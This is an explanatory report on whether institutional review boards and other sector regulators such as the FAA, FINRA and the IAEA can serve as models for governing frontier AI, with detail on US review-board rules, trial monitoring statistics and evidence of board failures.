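# Institutional Review Boards and Other Sector Oversight Models as Templates for AI Governance

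## Why are other fields' oversight bodies proposed as models for AI?

Medicine, aviation, nuclear power and finance all have bodies that check other people's risky work. A committee reviews the plan for a drug trial before it begins, government engineers certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and examiners regularly inspect banks' books. Artificial intelligence (AI) has little such oversight so far, and people who want more usually start from an existing body. In the summer of 2026, the chief executives of three leading AI companies each pointed to a different one within about five weeks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers. Sam Altman of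 OpenAI looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites around the world.

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman chose different models, but their proposals overlap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compared them that July, lists four points of agreement: outsiders should test the most capable models before public release, one body should set standards and be able to limit access to dangerous systems, the United States should lead, and less capable models should be exempt from the rules. They disagree about whether the government alone should have the final say. Amodei would let a federal agency block releases from its first day. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews by a body that the industry funds and the government oversees, and perhaps make them stricter later. Altman wants a US-led international forum, with access to models and markets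 as the reward for compliance.

The contrast is less clear-cut in the original texts. Altman's op-ed also cited aviation safety rules and international financial standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites cars and drugs alongside aeroplanes, and would accept private evaluators instead of an agency, provided the government authorises and inspects them. Two people could therefore use a label like "an FAA for AI" to mean quite different institutions.

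All three proposals also come from people the new body would oversee. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Axios notes that big companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. These concerns are a reason to read the details closely, but they don't prove that the proposals are wrong.

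The details may matter soon. The Trump administration had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. But by 20 July it was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argued that whether such a regulator worked would depend on its design.

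### Six forms of oversight

Oversight bodies do different jobs, and they do them at different moments. Six forms recur in proposals for AI.

| Form | What the overseer does | Familiar example | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | A committee weighs a research plan's risks to the people in the study, then approves it, refuses it or asks for changes | Institutional review board (IRB), in many countries called a research ethics committee | Before the study; the committee can also suspend one under way |
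| Product approval or certification | A regulator judges evidence that the maker had to produce, and the maker may not sell until the regulator is satisfied | FDA for drugs, FAA for aircraft | Before sale |
| Accident investigation | Investigators work out why something went wrong and recommend changes | US National Transportation Safety Board | After the harm |
| Continuous supervision | Officials with wide rights to information watch a company and choose what to examine | Bank examiners, resident inspectors at nuclear plants | During the activity |
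| Third-party audit | An outside firm, usually one that the company picks and pays, checks its accounts or practices against a standard | Auditors of company accounts | At intervals during the activity, mostly looking back |
| Supervised self-regulation | A private body that an industry funds writes rules for its members and punishes breaches, under a government agency's eye | FINRA, under the Securities and Exchange Commission | Before (rules), during (inspections) and after (penalties) |

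The limits of oversight depend on when it happens. An investigator who arrives after a crash can study what happened, but can protect only future passengers. A committee that reviews a plan in advance might protect even the first people at risk, but it has only the plan to go on. Real agencies combine these forms of oversight. The FAA, for example, certifies an aircraft design and then continues to monitor the airlines that fly it. The IAEA comes closest to continuous supervision, though it deals with states.

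For AI, the word "before" is ambiguous. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that companies hand over their models up to 30 days before release. By then training is over, and the company's own staff may have been using the model for some time. One of the dangers Amodei lists, AI that speeds up further AI research, could arise entirely inside the company before any release is planned.

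### Independence and authority

Five questions bring out how any of these bodies is built, whatever its sector:

1. Who appoints the overseers, and who can remove them?
2. Who pays them?
3. What may they see?
4. What may they stop?
5. Who may overrule them?

How an overseer is appointed, removed and paid determines its *independence*, meaning how little control politicians and the companies it oversees have over its position. Its *authority* is what it can compel, whether that is access to information, a change, a delay or a halt. An overseer has less of both if a minister can reverse its decisions, because its veto is weaker and it has a reason to keep the minister happy.

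People often run the two properties together, as if a "strong, independent regulator" had a single quality. Two invented cases pull them apart.

Suppose a country creates a Council on Model Safety. Judges appoint its seven members for single ten-year terms, an endowment pays their salaries, and no company or minister can dismiss them. But the council can review only what developers choose to send it, and it can only publish its opinion. If it announces that a new model is unfit for release, the developer can release the model anyway, and so has no need to put pressure on the council.

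A neighbouring country has an Inspectorate instead. Its staff can enter any data centre, read any record and hold back any model for as long as they like. Its whole budget comes from a levy on three companies, which renegotiate it every year and nominate the director. A month before the next round of talks, the inspectors find a serious fault in a model from the largest of the three. They could hold the model back, but they ask for some extra tests and the launch goes ahead on schedule.

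More legal powers would do nothing for the Inspectorate, and longer terms would do nothing for the council.

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) sketches a new US agency and treats its power and its independence as separate questions. The commission "could be relatively weak; it could be extraordinarily powerful", and either way, lawmakers would have to decide whether it should be independent, as Congress made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or sit under the president like the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Sunstein sees a good argument for independence in principle but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow it.

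### Frontier models and the rules that apply to them

Nearly all of these proposals concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, whereas older programs did one task each. A company that trains a frontier model is called a frontier developer. A model can leave the category when better ones appear.

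Any binding rule needs a more precise threshold for which models it covers, and there is no agreement on what that should be. Amodei would use the amount of computation used to train a model, which a company can estimate before training starts. Hassabis would use scores on a regularly updated set of benchmark tests, which track ability more directly but can't be run until a model exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a US executive order of June 2026 applies to "covered frontier models" whose skill at cyber operations passes a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency helps set that threshold and decides which models meet it. To make the assessments more independent, the article proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, check them, while the agencies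 keep the final decision.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) counted only a handful of companies as truly competitive at the leading edge of AI. Before its AI summit that year, the British government asked six companies for their safety policies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In September 2026, a partly different group of six signed a White House accord on AI safety: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia, which is best known for the chips that the others train on. Neither list includes a Chinese developer. An overseer of such a small industry would deal with the same few companies repeatedly and depend on them for much of what it knew.

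US federal checks on these companies were still voluntary in December 2026. President Trump's June order lets the government vet a model for up to a month before its release if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The order expressly rules out using it to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) stresses. Officials finished the testing framework in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The companies' promise under the accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December is also voluntary, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

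The Commerce Department has a unit that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is tiny, it had no permanent leader that month, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). According to the same Associated Press story, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By the five questions, then, CAISI is weak on authority, and its independence is unsettled.

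AI oversight in the United States is not entirely voluntary. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE reported, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Axios describes this and a later intervention over an OpenAI model as improvised regulation, which seems fair, since the government had the power to stop a model but no settled public procedure for deciding when to use it.

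Some states have gone further and passed binding laws. Amodei names three (SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois) and classes them all as transparency legislation, since they mainly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California's law has applied since January 2026 and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

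### What a comparison with another field can do

People use these comparisons in three ways, often within one document: to find designs, to persuade, and to prove that a design works.

The least demanding reason to look to other fields is to find designs to borrow. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, bases its scale of hazard levels on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels, and takes the idea of on-site examiners from banking and nuclear power. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes reusing an existing system, with states exchanging confidential safety reports over a platform that already serves financial regulators. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) draws on finance for fast-moving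 risks, cybersecurity for risks involving an adversary, corporate risk management for breadth, and environmental assessment for harm to society at large. It rejects nuclear power as a guide to fast-moving risks on the ground that the technology in the plants changes slowly.

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* that most such choices rest on intuition. They tried to improve on this by scoring US federal agencies on five measures: the number of restrictive terms in an agency's regulations, the share of its staff with doctorates, its fines against very large companies, and how often its rules mention risk assessment and the assessment of uncertainty. The EPA came first, and under one method of combining the measures it scored nearly twice as high as the second-placed Federal Reserve. The FAA, the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission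 also reached the top five per cent, so the familiar candidates are defensible, though none of the three chief executives had chosen the EPA.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues dropped a sixth measure, attention to rare catastrophes, because it gave no valid results. This leaves a gap, since many frontier AI proposals are about rare catastrophes. A count of words and fines also cannot establish that an agency prevents harm, although the researchers cite some evidence that more restrictive rules are associated with better safety. They present the list as cases worth studying and warn against reading it as an endorsement.

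People also use comparisons with existing agencies to persuade. Sunstein opens by observing that the United States has a Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an Environmental Protection Agency and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, then declares that it needs an AI commission as well. The list makes a new agency sound ordinary, whether or not the existing ones have succeeded, and the arguments about design come afterwards. A comparison can also count against a proposal, as when people in Washington use "an FDA for AI" as shorthand for the kind of regulation that officials say they do not want.

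An oversight body's track record matters only to the claim that its design works. A hazard scale can be worth borrowing even from a badly run agency. But someone who argues that AI should have an FAA because flying is safe has to show that certification contributed to that safety, which might instead be due to better engines or airlines' fear of losing passengers. They also have to show that AI resembles aviation in whatever respect made certification effective.

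Altman's appeal to the IAEA is a claim of this kind. The agency was founded in 1957 and policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, so rivals can evidently govern a dangerous technology together. Whether inspectors could verify compliance for AI is still an open question. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, whereas developers train models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into. A sector's record can also count against using it as a model. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) examines finance, the industry Hassabis took his model from, and concludes that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role at most and cannot replace public oversight.

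## How does medical research get reviewed before and during a study?

A large drug trial in the United States usually has two committees that protect its participants. An institutional review board reviews the plan before anyone enrols and can suspend the study later. A data monitoring committee follows the results as they accumulate, including the comparison between drug and placebo that the researchers can't yet see. This committee can only give advice, though, and the review board rarely sees the results it would need to decide whether to stop the trial.

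### How review boards began

In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It described 22 studies in which researchers had put patients at risk, often without telling them they were part of an experiment. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients and told them only that they would receive "some cells". Beecher argued that a conscientious, well-informed investigator was a more reliable safeguard than a signed consent form, but he did not conclude that committees should take over.

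The Tuskegee syphilis study, run by government doctors whose job was public health, made it hard to rely on investigators alone. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the US Public Health Service began following hundreds of African American men in 1932, some with syphilis and some without, to record the natural course of the disease. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but nobody offered it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

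Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required any institution seeking money from the federal health department for research on people to set up a review board. The act also created a national commission to work out the ethics of such research. The commission's Belmont Report, from the end of the 1970s, is named after the conference centre where the members first drafted it, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

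A board can check a study against each of the report's three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to, such as prisoners, so the board examines how researchers will obtain consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and making the benefits outweigh the risks by as much as possible. Justice concerns who bears the burden of research, so researchers shouldn't keep choosing the same kinds of people because they are easy to find or pressure.

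In 1991 HHS and other federal agencies turned these ideas into a shared regulation, the Common Rule, and by GAO's count 19 departments and agencies besides HHS follow some version of it. In 2017 the agencies issued a large revision, known in the regulation as the "2018 Requirements", and most of it took effect in January 2019. The revision exempted more kinds of research, dropped the yearly re-review of many low-risk studies, and moved the key facts to the start of the consent form. Since January 2020, a federally supported study at several US institutions has generally had to use a single board for all of them.

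### What the Common Rule says about boards

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires an institutional review board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science and at least one with a nonscientific field. At least one must have no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a study can answer the board's questions about it but can't otherwise take part in the review. The board may consult outside specialists, who don't vote.

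For a full review, a majority of the board's members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. A five-member board can therefore meet with three members and approve a study with two votes. GAO points out that the member from outside the institution does not have to attend.

To approve a study, the board has to find that it meets every one of these criteria:

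- The design keeps risks to participants as low as sound research allows.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and to the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of participants is fair.
- The researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative.
- They will document that consent, unless the board has waived the paperwork on grounds the rule allows.
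- Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep participants safe.
- Where appropriate, it protects their privacy and the confidentiality of their data.

Studies of children, prisoners and others who are easily pressured need extra safeguards. The hardest criterion to apply is probably the balance of risks and benefits, for which the regulation has no formula. Board members might have to weigh a small chance of liver damage in a few hundred participants against a treatment that could help many thousands of people later. They are supposed to leave out the long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as its influence on public policy.

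A board can approve a study, refuse it, or require changes first. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher reply. It re-examines riskier studies at least once a year, and it may send someone to watch how researchers obtain consent. It can suspend or end its approval if the researchers are not following its requirements or if the study has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants.

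Under Section 46.112, a dean or hospital president cannot approve a study that the board has refused. Even if the study would bring in a large grant, their only legal option is to persuade the board to change its decision. The university or hospital can still turn down a study that the board has approved, for instance because it costs too much.

### Exempt, expedited and full review

Much research never reaches a full board meeting. Anonymous surveys, ordinary classroom research and taste tests of wholesome food are exempt. So are brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions and dividing a small sum of cash with someone else. Under federal guidance, someone who knows the rules well, not the researcher, should decide whether a study is exempt. Some exemptions still require a board to check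 the privacy arrangements.

Expedited review is for listed types of research that carry no more than *minimal risk*, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or in a routine medical examination. Minor changes to approved studies can also get expedited review. The chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can refuse it, at a meeting with a majority of its members present.

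Trials of experimental drugs normally go to the full board.

### University boards, commercial boards and their federal overseers

About 2,300 boards were active in the United States in April 2021, and universities ran 56% of them, according to GAO. Organisations that neither conduct nor sponsor research ran another 2%, which GAO calls "independent" boards. These boards charge for reviews, and their clients include the companies whose studies they examine, so "commercial" is a less confusing name, although some are non-profit.

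Commercial boards are few, but they reviewed 48% of the drug research in an FDA database in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, though the pandemic may have inflated the later figure by slowing down hospitals and universities. Two companies with private equity owners, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the commercial boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the data.

Speed is one attraction of commercial boards. In GAO's small sample, two commercial boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about eighteen weeks. Members of university boards are mostly unpaid volunteers with other jobs, while commercial boards can pay their members and often meet at least weekly. University boards may also try to improve a study's design, which takes longer than checking whether the study will harm anyone.

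Several experts told GAO that a for-profit board has a reason to approve studies quickly, because it wants to keep the client. That seems right, but universities have a stake too, since they receive the research money. Neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules require a board to manage this kind of organisational conflict of interest. Even so, five of the six commercial boards in the sample barred people on the business side from membership, and four of the five other boards barred people who raise research funds.

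Two federal offices oversee the boards, and some studies fall under both. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, covers research that HHS conducts or pays for. Before starting such research, an institution must sign a written assurance that everyone involved, including the researchers and the board, will follow the regulations. OHRP reviews and approves these agreements. The FDA covers trials of the drugs, devices and other products it regulates, regardless of who funds them. Its rules for boards resemble the Common Rule, but it still requires yearly re-review of some low-risk studies for which the Common Rule has dropped that requirement. A privately funded study of a new surgical technique can fall outside both systems.

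In spring 2025 the Trump administration disbanded OHRP's advisory committee and cut the office's staff to about ten, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The *NIH Vigils Newsletter* (2026), from the campaign group 27 UNIHTED, also put the staff at ten in June 2026. The office was designed for 42 people and is responsible for 13,000 institutions, according to the newsletter.

The government also wants boards to move faster. HHS says in *Operation Trialblazer* (2026) that board approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can add up to 13 months before a trial enrols its first patient. In privately funded trials, each hospital's board may still review the same document separately. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the FDA proposed requiring these trials to use a single board, and in June 2026 HHS still described such a rule as under consideration.

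### One trial, from submission to suspension

Suppose a company wants to compare a new pill for heart failure with a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same, in 1,000 patients at twenty hospitals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, pays part of the cost. Both the Common Rule and the FDA's rules therefore apply, and one university's board reviews the trial for all twenty hospitals.

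In January the lead researcher submits the protocol (the detailed plan), the consent form and the recruitment posters. The company has separately filed its safety data with the FDA, which has 30 days to object before the trial can begin.

Seven of the board's eleven members, including a retired schoolteacher, meet in February. They think the research question is worth asking, but they don't like the consent form. An earlier study found signs of mild liver strain in a few patients, and the form doesn't mention this until page eleven. The board wants it at the front, with the other facts most likely to affect someone's decision to take part. It also wants blood tests for liver damage after two and four weeks, because the protocol has none until the third month.

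A member then asks why so many of the patients will come from nursing homes. The researcher answers that residents are easy to find and follow up. The principle of justice is meant to rule out this reasoning, and the researcher agrees to recruit more widely. However, the researcher objects to the early blood tests because extra hospital visits discourage patients, so the board agrees to have a visiting nurse do the tests instead.

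The review board approves the revised protocol in March, for one year. Officials at one hospital decide not to take part, as section 46.112 allows, because their pharmacy is short of staff. The other nineteen hospitals start enrolling participants.

In September, with 260 patients enrolled, one is hospitalized with jaundice and liver failure. The consent form had warned only of mild changes, so the researcher reports the case to the board as an unanticipated problem. Three weeks later, a second patient at the same hospital falls ill. The board asks for the records and learns that staff there had skipped the four-week liver test for nine patients.

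The board now has both grounds for suspension: unexpected serious harm and a breach of its requirements. It suspends its approval of the whole trial. No new patients can enrol, and doctors supervise current patients as they stop taking the pills. The board sends its reasons to the researcher, the hospitals and the federal agencies.

The board can't tell whether the pill was responsible. The trial is *blinded*, which means neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so their hopes don't influence what they report. Both sick patients might have been on the placebo. Even if someone told the board what those two were taking, it would still need liver results for the other 258 patients, broken down by group.

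### What a data monitoring committee can see

The trial's data monitoring committee evaluates unmasked data, according to Advarra's *Understanding FDA's 2024 Draft Guidance on DMCs* (2024), so it can compare the results of the people on the drug with those of the people on the placebo. The committee is usually a few doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, none of whom has another role in the trial.

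The company, meanwhile, should not see the comparative results during the trial. If it knew that its drug was slightly ahead, it might be tempted to change the plan to protect the lead, and if the hospitals found out, doctors might stop enrolling patients because they thought the question was settled. Committees therefore discuss these results in closed session. The FDA advises them to keep separate minutes for open and closed sessions, and it can ask for both sets after the trial, according to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*.

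King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) explains that a committee's main job is to recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. The *sponsor* is whoever takes responsibility for the study, here the company. In the heart-failure trial, the committee finds that both patients with liver failure were taking the drug, and that milder liver changes are more common on the drug than on the placebo. Nearly all of these patients already had liver disease. The committee recommends excluding people with liver disease and testing everyone else weekly for the first two months. The company agrees, the review board approves the new protocol and consent form, and the trial resumes.

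Many trials have no data monitoring committee. FDA regulations require one only for a special category of emergency research in which patients can't give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The FDA's broader guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is non-binding, and the agency lists it as a draft. NIH's own monitoring policy, in place since 1998, calls for a committee in riskier trials at several sites, and HHS says NIH will update the policy. A review board can also require a committee, because adequate data monitoring is one of its criteria for approval.

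### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

Monitoring committees watch for success as well as harm. Once a drug has clearly worked, it is hard to justify giving half the patients a placebo. But it is also hard to know when the evidence is clear, because a committee that checks the results often enough will eventually see an apparent benefit that is due to chance.

Statisticians measure the evidence with a number called *z*. They take the difference between the two groups and divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce. If the drug does nothing, *z* is still above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. By convention, researchers accept that risk of a false positive.

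The 5% applies to a single look. If a committee looked five times, each time at entirely new patients, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In a real trial, each look includes everybody from the earlier ones, so the results are correlated. With equally spaced looks, the correlation between look *j* and a later look *k* is √(*j*/*k*), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth. This overlap lowers the chance of a false positive to about 14%, as Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969. A trial that used 1.96 at all five looks would therefore have nearly three times the error rate it claimed.

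Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used remedy in 1979. It makes early success very hard to declare and relaxes the threshold as data come in. For *K* equally spaced looks, the threshold at look *k* is

*c* × √(*K*/*k*)

where *c* is the constant that keeps the total risk of a false positive, over all the looks together, at 5%. For five looks *c* is about 2.04. The threshold at the first look is therefore 2.04 × √5, or 4.56, and at the last it is 2.04 × √1, or 2.04.

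The table applies this to the heart-failure trial, with a look each time another 200 patients have finished their follow-up.

| Look | Patients so far | Risk of a false positive by now, using 1.96 every time | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | z in the invented trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5% | 4.56 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 400 | 8% | 3.23 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 600 | 11% | 2.63 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 800 | 13% | 2.28 | 2.58 |
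| 5 | 1,000 | 14% | 2.04 | Not reached |

At the second look, 60 of the 200 patients on the placebo (30%) have needed hospital treatment for their hearts, against 42 of the 200 on the drug (21%). The difference is 9 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.4, so z is 2.06. That would pass the ordinary threshold of 1.96, but the committee requires 3.23 at this look, so it recommends continuing. By the fourth look, the counts are 120 of 400 (30%) and 88 of 400 (22%). The difference is slightly smaller, but with twice as many patients the standard error has fallen to 3.1 points, which raises z to 2.58. This passes the fourth look's threshold of 2.28, and the committee recommends stopping the trial because the drug works.

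The method makes the final test of a trial only slightly harder to pass. A final z of 2.00 would count as a success in a study with only one look but would fail here, though few results fall in that gap. Stuart Pocock's older alternative, from 1977, uses the same threshold of about 2.41 at all five looks, which makes early stopping easier but the final test noticeably harder.

Trials often set a lower threshold for harm than for benefit, because waiting for a z-score of 4.56 would be too slow if patients were developing liver failure. Committees also use their judgement, since a few deaths from a rare cause can matter more than the z-score.

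The sponsor usually makes the final decision on the committee's recommendations. It may have a legitimate reason not to stop a trial early, since doing so leaves less evidence about side effects, but it may also have a lot of money at stake. If the committee recommends a change because of unexpected serious harm, the sponsor should check whether it must report this to the FDA, as Hogan Lovells notes. Once the FDA or the review board knows, either can halt the trial without the sponsor's consent, so the sponsor has some reason to follow the committee's safety advice even though the committee can't enforce it.

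### Who controls the two committees

The five questions get rather different answers for the two bodies.

| Question | Institutional review board | Data monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | The institution or company that runs the board, within the Common Rule's limits on membership | Usually the sponsor |
| Who pays them? | The institution, though many university members are unpaid volunteers; at a commercial board, clients' fees | Usually the sponsor |
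| What may they see? | The protocol, consent forms, progress reports and reports of injuries; they may also watch the research itself, but they don't normally see results by group | Results by group while the trial is still running |
| What may they stop? | Any study they review, before it starts or during it | Nothing directly; they recommend |
| Who may overrule them? | Nobody at the institution can reverse a refusal, though officials can block a study that the board approved | The sponsor |

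Federal agencies can sometimes bypass a review board. The head of an agency makes the final decision on whether the Common Rule covers a particular activity, and can waive parts of the rule for classes of research if the alternative procedures are consistent with the Belmont principles. The agency must normally publish the waiver and its reasons.

A review board is least protected from its institution in how its members are appointed and removed. The Code of Federal Regulations specifies what kinds of people must sit on a board, but not who chooses them, how long they serve or what would justify removing them. A university can't overturn its board's refusal to approve a lucrative trial, but the Common Rule doesn't prevent it from replacing the members who voted no.

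## Do review boards protect people?

Review boards probably do protect people, but nobody knows how well. American boards have had the power to stop research since the 1970s, and federal officials have mostly checked the boards' procedures rather than whether participants were any safer. The limited evidence comes from an undercover test, a few comparisons between boards, inspectors' records, and studies in which somebody died.

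### The undercover test of 2009

In 2008, GAO investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address and wrote a plan to test a device that didn't exist, as Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators forged a medical licence for their lead researcher and sent the plan to three commercial boards, chosen because they asked for relatively little initial paperwork.

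Two of the boards raised so many objections that the investigators gave up. One board noticed that the plan referred to animal tests and asked to see the results. A member of the other later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, asked for a consent form in simpler language and then approved the study unanimously. Its members thought the device was "probably very safe", according to their minutes. The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. Nobody at Coast checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of the device, or asked for the animal results.

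Coast protested that it was the victim of a fraud. According to its account in Applied Clinical Trials, it had asked for proof that the researcher was a licensed doctor and had received a forgery. That is a fair complaint about the licence, which none of the three boards questioned, but the forgery doesn't explain why only Coast thought the study was safe.

Coast was overseeing about 300 active studies by some 3,000 researchers, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter*. It agreed to stop reviewing new studies under FDA rules and to admit no new participants to existing ones. That same month, it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its work, Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported.

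The investigators also set up their own fake review board, which had no medical expertise and used another mailbox as its address. They advertised "Fast Approval!" and registered the board with HHS through an online form. A real company then sent them a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five more companies enquired. The trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have approved the new clinic even if it had not registered.

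HHS also accepted a written assurance from the fake company that named the fake board as its reviewer. Officials told Kutz that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month and did not check whether the information was true. The officials didn't think further checks would be worthwhile even with more staff. GAO notes that OHRP later added a disclaimer to its website that registration does not mean OHRP has judged a board competent.

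Three boards are too few to estimate how often boards make this kind of mistake, especially since the investigators avoided boards with the most demanding paperwork. The test is still unusually informative because the investigators knew in advance that a careful board should object.

### Shopping for a lenient board

If the device company had been real, its business would have gone to Coast rather than to the two careful boards. HHS's inspector general had warned in 1998 that a company that disliked one board's criticisms could take its plan to a second board without mentioning the first. Some commercial boards wanted a federal rule requiring companies to disclose earlier reviews. The FDA asked for comments on such a rule in 2002 but dropped the idea in 2006.

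Even a low error rate becomes a problem if a company can keep applying to new boards. Suppose each board has a one in ten chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, and the boards' mistakes are independent. A company willing to approach five boards would have a 1 − 0.9⁵ chance of approval, or about 41%. Real boards probably tend to miss the same things, which would lower the figure. But the company also learns from each refusal what to leave out of its next application, which would raise it.

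Mergers have reduced the number of commercial boards and created closer ties between boards and drug companies. The New York Times' *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research* found that the parent company of Ozempic's maker, Novo Nordisk, bought a stake in the review company WCG in late 2019. WCG reviewed 17 of Novo's trials in about seven years before that and at least 46 in the six years after. Novo's expanding research on Ozempic's main ingredient might explain some of the increase. WCG has denied having a conflict of interest. Its reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the investment affected them.

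Former employees of Advarra, WCG's main competitor, told the newspaper that they had quotas for processing consent forms. Advarra denied this and said it recommends changes to the vast majority of the plans it reviews. Quotas would be worrying, but fast reviews aren't necessarily careless. In the 1998 report, commercial boards took about 11 days to reach a first decision and boards at academic medical centres took about 37, but the inspector general had no basis for judging which did the better job.

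### One study, 43 boards

Researchers who ran the same study at many hospitals used to need approval from a board at each hospital. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery et al., 2006) describes a low-risk study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to a full board meeting, and one refused it as too dangerous. Twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

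*Problematic Variation in Local Institutional Review of a Multicenter Genetic Epidemiology Study* (McWilliams et al., 2003) describes a similar experience with a genetic study of cystic fibrosis. Seven of 31 boards gave the study expedited review, and the others required a full meeting. The boards' estimates of the risk ranged from minimal to high.

Some disagreement is reasonable, because one clinic may have sicker patients or less experienced staff than another. But local conditions can hardly explain verdicts ranging from "exempt" to "too dangerous" for the same low-risk study, so some of the boards must have misjudged it. It is less clear whether boards disagree as much about dangerous trials, because most of the evidence, apart from the undercover test, concerns low-risk studies like these two.

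The single-board rule for federally supported research has made such comparisons rarer. The rule saves a great deal of time, but one board's mistake now affects every hospital in a study.

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers 43 studies of American boards. The studies looked at who sat on boards, how long reviews took and how much decisions varied, but none measured how well boards protect participants. GAO cites this review and three later publications, the last from 2020, as evidence that there is still no validated way to measure this.

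### What federal inspectors check

From 2010 to 2021 the FDA completed 1,599 inspections of review boards, or about 133 a year. OHRP completed 88 in the same period, most of them in response to complaints. OHRP told GAO it aims for three or four routine inspections a year. More than 1,600 American organisations run boards that fall under OHRP, so at four inspections a year it would need about 400 years to visit them all.

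The two agencies' results are very different. The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections overall and 7% of its inspections of commercial boards. OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 42% of its inspections overall and 52% of its routine ones. One likely reason is that OHRP's inspections are more thorough. Its teams of eight to ten people examine 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet, while the FDA's inspectors examine up to three studies.

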